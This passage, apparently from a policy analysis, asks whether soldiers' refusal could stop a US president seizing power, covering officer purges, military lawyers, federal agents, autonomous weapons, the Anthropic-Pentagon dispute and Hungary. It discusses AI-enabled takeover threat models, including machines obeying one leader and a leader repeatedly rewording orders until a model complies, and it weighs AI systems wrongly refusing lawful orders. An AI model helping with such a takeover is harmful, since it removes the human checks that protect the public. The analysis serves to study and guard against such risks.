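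Many of the promotions were blocked over diversity, which has little to do with whether an officer would refuse to close Congress. One woman lost her promotion to admiral after serving as a diversity recruiter 20 years earlier, according to Just Security's *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*. But the way candidates were screened is relevant. Senators Brian Schatz and Cory Booker, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Cory Booker (2026), cite reports that Hegseth and his aides ordered officials to search online for photos, videos or news articles about the candidates that might anger him. Some officials tried to show that the officers had only followed Pentagon policy at the time, but it made no difference. If that is right, officers have learned that carrying out one administration's lawful policy can block their promotion under the next.

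Some officers lost their posts after giving unwelcome advice. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse was removed as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after his analysts doubted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Jaffe and colleagues also report that Hegseth soured on Admiral Holsey, the commander in Latin America, after Holsey questioned the boat strikes. Holsey's case is closer to refusal because his doubts were about an order to kill.

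The best evidence of selection for personal loyalty concerns former subordinates of Milley, who opposed using active-duty troops against protesters in 2020. Jaffe and colleagues report that Hegseth delayed or cancelled promotions for at least four officers because they had worked for Milley. One was Major General James Work, whose ten predecessors in command of the 82nd Airborne Division were all promoted to three-star rank. Hegseth appears to have punished these officers for their association with someone who resisted the president, regardless of their own conduct.

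Lieutenant General Jonathan Braga is an exception. Conservative critics attacked him for promoting diversity, yet he took over the command that runs the military's most secretive special operations units because officers Hegseth respected backed him. But when General Christopher LaNeve became acting head of the Army, the Pentagon's spokesman said Hegseth trusted him to carry out the administration's vision "without fault".

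The record therefore contains fairly good evidence that officers have been selected for their political outlook and, in a smaller number of cases, for personal loyalty. It contains only weak evidence of a plan to use the army unlawfully. El Cronista mentions reports that some officers lost their jobs after disagreeing about troops on American streets, and confirmation of those reports would change this judgement considerably. Even without such a plan, the removals may make refusal less likely if the officers most willing to object are the ones who leave.

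### Removing the lawyers

Hegseth gave a more explicit reason for dismissing the lawyers. He said he didn't want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", though he added that he wanted the best advice on lawful orders, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). Tim Parlatore, a lawyer who has represented both Hegseth and Trump, argued that the Navy's legal leadership needed reform, and a court had found that one former head interfered unlawfully in a rape case. Hegseth removed two top lawyers, though many accounts say he fired three. The Navy's top lawyer had already retired, and Hegseth opened that post, which an acting officer was filling.

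Such posts don't normally change hands with the presidency. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, explains why the lawyer on a commander's own staff may not help her much when she doubts an order, even though the corps has lost only two of its thousands of members.

Suppose a division commander receives an order for armed patrols alongside city police. Her lawyer represents the Defense Department, so he can't confidentially advise her on whether to disobey, and he may be committing a crime if he encourages her to. He can only pass the question to the lawyer at the next headquarters, who passes it up again until it reaches the legal adviser of whoever issued the order. If that adviser says the order is lawful, her lawyer relays the answer and tries to settle her doubts. Military defence lawyers may take her case only after someone has begun proceedings against her.

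Maurer argues that a legal objection has the most effect at the top. A president who controls a handful of senior legal posts can therefore shape the advice that reaches hundreds of commanders. Brigadier General Eric Widmar held one of those posts, as legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In July 2026 he retired nearly a year early, and he told Rutledge that his reasons were personal (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*).

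Hegseth has also reorganised the lower levels of the military's legal staff. In March 2025 he commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps (Defense One, 2026). A year later he told the services to divide legal work between uniformed lawyers and the general counsels, who are civilian political appointees. He said legal offices had grown bloated and kept military lawyers away from commanders in the field, and he gave the services 45 days to report and six months to make changes (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reports that several military lawyers feared he would gut legal oversight. The administration has also used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special federal prosecutors, according to Ioanes's *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026).

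### Choosing willing units

A president doesn't need to change the whole force if he can find the parts of it that will obey. Suppose 30% of battalion commanders would carry out a particular unlawful order and he needs five battalions. If he picks them at random and each commander decides independently, the chance that all five obey is about 0.2%.

Suppose a president needs five commanders to obey an order, and 30% of all commanders would. If he picked five at random, the chance that all of them would obey would be about 0.2%. Now suppose his staff can screen commanders by their records and reputations, passing 80% of those who would obey and 20% of those who would refuse. About 63% of the commanders who pass would obey, and the chance that all five would rises to 10%. A second, independent check of the same accuracy raises it to about 51%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much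 moderately accurate screening can help. The average willingness to obey in a survey can therefore mislead a forecaster, because the president would not choose commanders at random.

Asking for volunteers is an easier way to screen out people who might refuse, because those with doubts don't come forward. The National Guard deployments partly worked this way. Governors who supported the president offered troops for Washington, and others declined. After the first Portland ruling, the administration turned to troops from other states.

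In August 2025 Trump also ordered the Pentagon to set up a standing National Guard quick reaction force that could deploy anywhere in the country. He presented it as a way to restore public order. A month later he told hundreds of generals that American cities could serve as "training grounds", according to The Atlantic's *Hundreds of Generals Try to Keep a Straight Face*. A standing force makes it easier to choose people in advance who are unlikely to refuse orders, though nobody has shown that the Pentagon screens the force's members for their politics.

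Replacing units that might refuse is harder in a sudden self-coup, because the nearest units may not be the willing ones, and moving others takes time and attracts attention. After General Xu refused in 1989, Deng had sixteen days to bring in other armies. A president who needs to act before Congress meets the next morning has to rely mainly on troops already near Washington.

### Using armed federal agencies

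The president can also use civilian officers instead of the military. In 2020, federal agencies employed about 137,000 full-time officers with authority to make arrests and carry firearms, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't restrict them, so he can send them to enforce federal law in a city without invoking the Insurrection Act.

The largest recent growth has been in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. Congress gave it about $75 billion in July 2025, and in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. The administration says it needs them to carry out the deportations Trump promised voters.

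The government has already used civilian officers where using soldiers was controversial. While Esper and Milley were arguing against using active-duty troops in June 2020, the Justice Department brought prison riot teams and other federal officers into Washington. In January 2026, the administration sent about 3,000 immigration officers to the Minneapolis area. The Pentagon put about 1,500 soldiers on standby for Minnesota, but the operation went ahead without them. Officers shot and killed two American citizens that month. The administration said the officers had acted in self-defence, but it began withdrawing officers in February after a public outcry.

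This shows that a president can quickly put thousands of armed people into a city without asking a general, though none of it was a seizure of power, and police officers enforcing immigration law are doing their ordinary job. *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (Brooks 2025) argues that a narrow focus on relations between soldiers and civilian leaders hides risks from other, newer means of coercion.

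Civilian law enforcement officers swear the same oath to the Constitution as military officers, but they risk less by refusing because they can resign without facing a court-martial. However, many joined to carry out a particular policy, and they lack the military's long training in staying out of politics. They couldn't hold the country against a hostile army, but they wouldn't need to if the army stayed in barracks, as American officers might think neutrality requires. A president with enough police for the job could then proceed without the army's help.

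### What research finds about purges and parallel forces

Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing, because rulers have mostly used them to prevent coups. In 1999 James Quinlivan described how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own group, built a second armed force beside the regular army, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another.

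Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 for *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had armed forces outside military command. But creating a new force of this kind made a coup attempt more likely in the following year, apparently because officers resented the rival. A US president would probably face little of this risk, because American officers are very unlikely to attempt a coup. The president would still gain a second force that could do work the army declines.

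Loyalty based on careers and money may not last. In 2010 Theodore McLauchlin compared armies facing rebellions and found that soldiers from a favoured ethnic group tended to stay loyal while others deserted. Individual rewards were less effective at keeping soldiers loyal, because they lose their value once the ruler looks likely to fall. An American president would select people by politics or ambition, which probably produces weaker loyalty than shared ethnicity does. His appointees might obey while he seemed to be winning and abandon him quickly if he didn't.

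A leader can still find willing people among those who want to advance their careers. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel (2020) examined the careers of 4,287 Argentine army officers around the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. Officers who had done badly early on were more likely to join the secret police, where they could repair a stalled career. This suggests that a leader can recruit people for repression from among those passed over for promotion. A leader who makes ordinary promotion less predictable also gives successful officers a reason to please him.

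Replacing officers and units that might refuse makes a military less competent. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge showed that armies fight badly when leaders promote for loyalty, restrict training and centralise command to prevent coups. Iraq's army improved late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls. Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026), in *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, warn of lower morale and weaker cohesion in the US military. Frankel (2026), in *Uniformed Conformity*, contrasts Hegseth with General George Marshall, who removed officers around the start of the Second World War because they were unfit to fight it.

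The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, so Trump has a strong reason to want capable commanders. He was reportedly surprised and worried when Driscoll described the effect of the dismissals on the Army, according to Digi24's *Haos la Pentagon* (2026), which relays a report in *The Atlantic*. But guarding a building or detaining a senator takes much less skill than fighting Iran. A leader who wants only a few compliant units near the capital can replace officers there and leave the rest of the army alone, with little loss of fighting ability.

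### What limits replacement

The Senate confirms generals and admirals, which slows a president down but doesn't stop him. In April 2025 it confirmed General Caine as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, although he had held none of the posts the law normally requires and Trump had to waive the rule. Democrats will be able to reject nominees once they take control of the Senate in January 2027, but they can't reinstate dismissed officers, and the president can leave jobs empty or rely on acting officers. A hostile Senate would therefore make it harder for a president to remake the leadership over several years, but would do little to stop him from having a willing general in place for a single week.

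Hegseth may also have exceeded his powers over promotions. The law lets the president remove names from a promotion list, and Just Security argues that he has delegated this power to the defence secretary only for ranks below general or admiral. Officers could sue or ask a records board to restore them, but either route could take longer than they have left in their careers.

The size of the officer corps is a stronger limit. The active-duty military has more than 200,000 officers, trained in the same rules about lawful orders, and the known dismissals and blocked promotions affect about 80 people. Colonels and lieutenant colonels command the brigades and battalions that would have to act, and most of them have never dealt with Hegseth. A president who needed tens of thousands of troops could not replace enough of these officers. But colonels hope to become generals, and they know that Hegseth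 now reviews the promotion list. If the plan needs only two thousand people, a large officer corps gives the president more candidates to choose from.

Resentment has had political effects. Nancy Lacore, a vice admiral whom Hegseth dismissed in August 2025, won a House seat in November 2026 and says she would vote to remove him, according to The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired*. House Republicans blocked an attempt to impeach him that month. Resentment probably does less to encourage refusal inside the forces, because the angriest officers tend to leave. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has long taught senior officers, tells them not to use resignation to stir public controversy. Officers who follow that advice give those who stay little idea of why they left.

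Successors can still oppose the leader who chose them. Trump picked Milley as chairman against his defence secretary's advice and also appointed Esper, and both opposed him in 2020. In Egypt, President Morsi promoted Sisi to defence minister in 2012, and Sisi overthrew him a year later. Trump's second administration vets candidates more carefully, so forecasters should expect fewer such surprises, but still some. In 2026 the commanders for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America and the head of the Navy all formally objected to extending deployments for the Iran war, according to Axios. At least two of them had replaced officers who were forced out or retired early. They objected because the deployments strained their forces, not because they thought the order unlawful, and the Pentagon called such objections standard.

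## Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons

A leader who replaces officers still depends on the people he appoints, and they can refuse as well. Weapons that need nobody to aim or fire them might end that dependence. Forethought makes the fullest case for this, in an argument with four premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders has limited what rulers could do.
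2. AI and robots could become able to do those people's work.
3. Armed forces might build the machines to obey one leader, even against the law.
4. The leader might need only a small automated force, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

If all four are true, one person could take over a state without persuading a single soldier.

### Testing the premises

Past cases support the first premise, though the number of people a ruler needs varies widely. Deng needed tens of thousands of troops to retake Beijing, while a president who only wants to stop a vote might need two thousand people for one night. Machines would have to take over less work to carry out a smaller plan.

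The second premise is a forecast about technology. Forethought has in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, weapons design and cyber attack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 it noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within 5 or 10 years, and that others disagreed. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with enough production. These costs matter only if the robots can do a soldier's job, and no army has yet fielded one that can search a building, restrain a person who resists and carry him downstairs.

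Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, but gives three reasons why the pressure might fail. The head of state is usually the lawful commander and can insist that weapons obey him. Nobody has decided what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. And in a crisis, generals may field the systems before anyone answers that question. In Forethought's example, officials buy robots during a confrontation with a rival power and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first.

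A president may not need hidden code to make American autonomous weapons obey him, because weapons that never refuse orders from their chain of command already obey the president at the top of it. They would obey whoever holds the office, so his successor would control them from noon on inauguration day, provided the successor received the access codes. A president trying to stay in office unlawfully would therefore need help from whoever manages the codes.

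The fourth premise is the weakest as applied to the United States. In the coups it refers to, a few battalions of perhaps 500 to 1,000 soldiers each won because the rest of the army stood aside. According to Singh, officers stand aside when they think their colleagues have already accepted the outcome. Officers elsewhere who saw robots around the Capitol would learn that someone controlled the robots, but not what other officers thought. The active-duty Army has roughly 450,000 soldiers, and some of them could jam the robots' signals, cut their power or destroy them. But robots wouldn't waver in front of television cameras the way the Soviet committee's forces did in 1991, and the plotters would have to recruit fewer people who might talk.

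### What American weapons can do alone

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon separates autonomous weapons from two kinds that leave people more control. An operator can watch and halt a human-supervised weapon, and a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that these categories need updating.

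For decades, some American weapons have been able to fire without a person choosing each target. The Navy's Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles, entered service around 1980 and can detect, track and shoot at incoming objects once the crew switches it to automatic. Patriot air-defence batteries have a similar mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the software misclassified the aircraft as missiles. These weapons protect ships and bases from attack and would be of almost no use for closing a legislature.

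Much less is public about offensive weapons that choose human targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, and such weapons were not yet in widespread development. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) in an autonomous weapon. Secret programmes could exist, so the armed forces may be able to do more than is publicly known.

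The Pentagon's plans are much more ambitious. In December 2025 Hegseth said it would buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027, most of them of a type flown by a person. In June 2026 Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which should lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) reports that the Army issued instructions the next day and wants to field autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems, and supply boats by fiscal year 2028.

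The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, said in October that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that commanders in the Pacific and Europe will be able to choose different mixtures, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That variety would make it harder for a hacker or a dishonest supplier to take control of all the systems at once. A single command with its own trained units could make taking control easier, since a leader would have fewer officers to win over. The president can create the command on his own authority and tell Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander.

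The examples come from foreign wars, and a drone that can find a tank in an open field might not be good at telling a senator from her staff in a crowded corridor.

### The Pentagon's rules and how easily they change

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. A commander may exercise enough judgment by deciding to release the weapon in a particular area, for a particular purpose, after checking that this complies with the law of war.

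The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve a covered weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", which is easier to claim during a war, and the president can dismiss the deputy secretary and any of the reviewers.

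He can also have the directive rewritten, because it is Pentagon policy and no statute requires it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, report any waiver, and submit a yearly account of approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. To block a change, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over a veto.

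Even if it remains unchanged, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons offers little protection against a power grab, because it was written mainly to prevent malfunctions. Testers have to show that a weapon works as its commander and operator intend, and a weapon that reliably carried out a president's unlawful order would pass that test. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a surveillance drone that follows protesters home.

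The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would put parts of this into law, including the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. Republicans on the committee accepted this text, which closely follows a Democratic bill. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

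The records and the stop button are the most useful provisions for someone worried about a coup. Records would give investigators evidence afterwards. A stop button would give one more person the chance to refuse, as long as the president didn't also choose that person.

### Fewer people or none

Autonomous weapons can weaken military refusal as a check on a leader well before they replace soldiers entirely, because partial automation reduces the number of people who must obey him. Under full replacement, he can secure power without anyone else's agreement once he has given the order.

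Partial automation can matter a lot, as the earlier screening example shows. A president who needed five battalion commanders, and could screen candidates moderately well, had a 10% chance that all five would obey. If drones and sensors let two battalions do the work of five, the chance that both commanders obey rises to 40%. If one battalion is enough, it is 63%. The chance rises even though the machines in this example do nothing unlawful by themselves, because the president needs fewer commanders to obey.

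Each remaining person also becomes more important. If an operator supervising twenty armed robots walks away, the leader loses the use of twenty robots instead of one rifleman. Colonel Kim had similar leverage over the helicopters in Seoul. A leader would therefore try to fill a few technical posts with loyal people and keep spares ready. That is easier than finding thousands of loyal soldiers, but a mistake does more damage.

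Remote operators may also find it easier to obey orders. The volunteers in Milgram's best-known experiment could not see the person receiving the shocks. When volunteers in another version had to hold the person's hand against the shock plate, the share who continued to the highest level fell from 65% to 30%. Drone crews watch people closely on screen, sometimes for days, so physical distance is not the only factor. But a crew in Nevada would not hear a crowd in Washington, and nobody in the crowd could persuade them to stop.

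### Work that still needs people

Unmanned aircraft have needed large crews on the ground. Air Force officials said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who watched the video. Small disposable drones need far fewer people, but someone still has to charge and arm them, carry them to the launch point and replace the ones that break.

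Mechanics' ability to refuse protects a country more the longer an attempt to seize power lasts. They could prepare a fleet for an ordinary exercise, and the leader could use it the next night without telling them why. By the following week, the machines would need batteries, spare parts and ammunition, and the mechanics would know what they were for. Their refusal would come late but could still matter, much as strikes have mattered after conventional coups. The Army's planned autonomous resupply boats would reduce the need for people to deliver supplies, but not to repair the machines.

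Commanding an operation also takes staff officers, who turn an order such as "secure the Capitol" into routes, times and rules for firing, and adjust when something unexpected happens, such as senators leaving by a different door. Many of these officers see enough of the plan to understand its purpose. If AI systems took over military planning, the leader would no longer have to show them the whole plan. This could remove an important opportunity for refusal even if no robots were deployed.

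Holding a city is the hardest task to automate. Military planners have often used the rule of thumb that a place with serious unrest needs about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Washington, with roughly 700,000 residents, that is 14,000 people, nearly three times as many as the Guard deployment at its largest. If machines did three-quarters of the work, the leader would still need 3,500 people. The rule is crude and comes from foreign occupations, and a leader might need far fewer people if most residents stayed at home.

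The evidence from the war in Ukraine is mixed on whether machines can replace soldiers. Drones cause a large share of the casualties, yet both armies still need infantry to hold ground. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only flying drones and ground robots to make Russian soldiers surrender. Frightening people into surrendering is easier than governing a neighbourhood, but fear may be enough for a leader who only has to keep legislators out of a building for a day.

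Yoon ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly in Seoul. Present autonomous weapons could have blocked the doors or killed people inside, but they could not have removed 190 members unharmed. A leader relying on these weapons would have to threaten a massacre where he might have preferred arrests, and he would probably lose allies whose help he still needs.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

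In 2026 the Pentagon fought publicly over autonomous weapons with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

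In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Officials grew more concerned that Anthropic might try to limit the military's work because of news reports that Claude had helped in that month's operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had asked about it.

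Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if the company didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might also use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Amodei refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

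Trump said that the commander in chief, not a company, decides how the military fights. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On this account, the Pentagon was defending the commander in chief's authority and had no plan to do what Anthropic feared. But the spokesman's assurance is compatible with the directive, because "human involvement" can mean a commander's decision to release the weapon.

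Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that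 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has in practice got what it wanted. A spokesman said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect companies other than Anthropic. The Pentagon argued that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They relied partly on an incident in which Claude declined to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later resolved the problem. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version after delivery,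 according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The majority also concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic did nothing more to the model, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). So while the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier partly because its product might decline an instruction. The dissenting judge thought the law required a malicious motive, which nobody had shown.

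The case doesn't show that the Pentagon wants machines that would help with a coup, because a coup is not a lawful use and the clause Hegseth demanded would not authorise one. But the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide what counted as lawful, and a supplier that couldn't see how the military used its model would have no way to object.

### Refusal by companies and their staff

People who build weapons can refuse to work on them long before any soldier receives an order. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

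A single company's refusal, as in Maven and the Anthropic dispute, delays the military only until it switches suppliers, which took months in Anthropic's case. In a slow takeover, such a delay may hardly matter. It could matter more if only one or two companies could build what the leader needed, as Forethought thinks may happen. But then the leader would also have only one or two chief executives to persuade or compel, and one of them might be the person attempting the takeover.

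Staff at different AI companies could refuse together, and there are signs that some would. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Forethought's policy paper proposes a standing coalition of researchers at AI companies who would individually pledge not to work on certain uses. The proposal is modeled on the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. The federation supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

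AI researchers are in some ways better placed than soldiers to refuse. They can resign without facing a court-martial, their skills are scarce, and they can read one another's objections online. Their major disadvantage is that they have to refuse while the request still looks like an ordinary software contract, years before anyone knows whether a leader will misuse the result. If AI systems take over most AI research, fewer people will be able to refuse.

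Once a company hands over a model, its staff can't see how the government uses it, and contracts often forbid the company to keep any data. But if the model has learned to decline certain orders, it keeps that training when it runs on the Pentagon's systems.

### Machines that refuse

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for "law-following AI". AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government, they proposed, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to take illegal actions on their behalf. Replacing soldiers with machines that reliably refused to close a legislature would make an army harder to misuse, because threats, promotions and group pressure would have no effect on the machines.

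The rule would have to be much more specific than "follow the law". Forethought's policy paper lists several open questions: which laws the system must follow, how it should decide whether an action probably breaks one, and in which settings the duty should apply. An AI system in the captain's place at the ballot warehouse would face the same legal uncertainty she did. It could read every relevant statute and court ruling in seconds, and if it coordinated several units, it might notice an unlawful purpose that no single captain could see. But it would know only what its users told it, and a leader could give it a false report of an armed attack.

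Copies of one model also tend to make the same decision. If twenty independent commanders each have an 80% chance of obeying an order, the chance that all twenty obey is about 1%. For twenty robots running the same software, it could be nearly 80%. A leader with access to the model could also privately test thousands of ways to word and justify an order until one worked, which he could not do with generals. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to write such justifications. It recommends buying systems from several suppliers, which would restore some of the independence.

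Military leaders make the serious objection that a machine that can refuse orders weakens human control over weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box". A weapon that wrongly refuses an order in battle can get soldiers killed. The engineers who decide what the machine will refuse are also unelected, unlike the president.

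Even a low rate of wrongful refusals would matter to a general. A system that receives 100,000 lawful orders a year would wrongly refuse 100 of them if its error rate were one in a thousand. Some of those refusals might come in combat, while the unlawful order the system is supposed to stop may never come. If the duty to refuse covered only force inside the United States, and one order in a hundred fell into that category, the same error rate would produce one wrongful refusal a year.

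This suggests a narrow rule in which Congress, not a company, could list a few acts that military AI must never carry out at home, such as detaining legislators or firing on unarmed people. The AI would refuse those orders but never act against the person giving them. A commander who thought a refusal was mistaken could use the manual control that the Senate committee's draft requires, but he would then need a human operator, who could also refuse.

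Other safeguards don't rely on a machine's judgement. Forethought's policy paper suggests requiring several people to authorise certain uses, limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and programming weapons not to operate in certain places (geofencing). A president could order engineers to remove these limits, but that would take time and involve people who might object or tell Congress. The limits would at least give people a chance to refuse while refusal could still help.

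For now, suppliers have an incentive to build machines that obey. They know that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business after insisting on limits, and that the appeals court treated possible refusal as a legitimate security concern. Forethought reports that current military AI is designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for legality. Congress could require military AI to act lawfully, much as agencies must already buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral under an executive order. But nobody has shown that a model can meet such a requirement when a determined leader controls the information it receives.

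### Signs that soldiers are becoming less necessary

Forecasters don't have to guess how far automation has gone, because much of it would leave public traces.

| Development | Where outsiders might see it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon withdraws or loosens its directive, or waives reviews | Notices to congressional defence committees | The January 2023 version still applied in spring 2026 |
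| Weapons that choose human targets enter service | The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress | Officials had confirmed none by March 2026 |
| One operator controls many armed machines | Army exercises and new unit structures | The Army has ordered autonomous units and wants several systems by fiscal 2028 |
| Machines take over supply and repair | Army contracts | Resupply boats are planned; repair is not on the Army's published list |
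| One command controls autonomous forces | Notice to Congress and a Senate confirmation | The Pentagon aims for October 2027 |
| Suppliers give up the right to limit uses | Contract terms and lawsuits | Hegseth has required "any lawful use" since January 2026 |

The last row has changed the most, and it concerns permission more than ability. If police, federal agents or the Guard used armed autonomous machines in American cities, that would deserve more weight than any of these signs. Weapons for a war in the Pacific have to find ships and aircraft, whereas a leader seizing power needs machines that a small crew can operate among civilians and near government buildings. An agency that bought such machines for crowd control or to guard buildings would solve the leader's technical problem, even if it didn't intend to.

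Forecasters should also watch for these developments together. A large drone fleet leaves most of the human check in place if it depends on many independent commanders and thousands of mechanics. A much smaller fleet could remove most of that check if one loyal headquarters can plan for, launch and control it for three days. Public evidence suggests that the United States has neither kind of fleet yet, so a forecast that ends in 2028 should assume that a forcible seizure of power still needs soldiers. Over ten years or more, that assumption is much less safe, because the Pentagon intends to automate several of the tasks that now require soldiers' consent.

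## Taking power without giving soldiers an unlawful order

Even if every American soldier would refuse a plainly unlawful order, a leader could take control of much of the state without giving one. In a gradual takeover he works through appointments, laws and budgets, and soldiers have no say in any of these.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In the gradual takeovers that Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, each change either passes some kind of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can say that voters authorised it. In Turkey, for example, voters approved constitutional changes in 2010 that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 parliament let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees the judiciary, and within six months the government had removed more than 3,000 judges.

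Hungary is one of the best-documented cases. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in 2010, according to Good Authority. Two-thirds of the seats is enough to amend Hungary's constitution, so Orbán could change almost any rule legally.

| Year | What the government or its majority did | How it could defend the step | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Elected Péter Polt, an ally of Orbán, as chief prosecutor for nine years | Parliament always elects the chief prosecutor | Influence over whom to prosecute |
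| 2010–11 | Let the governing party nominate Constitutional Court judges alone and enlarged the court from 11 to 15 | Voters had chosen the majority | A friendlier court |
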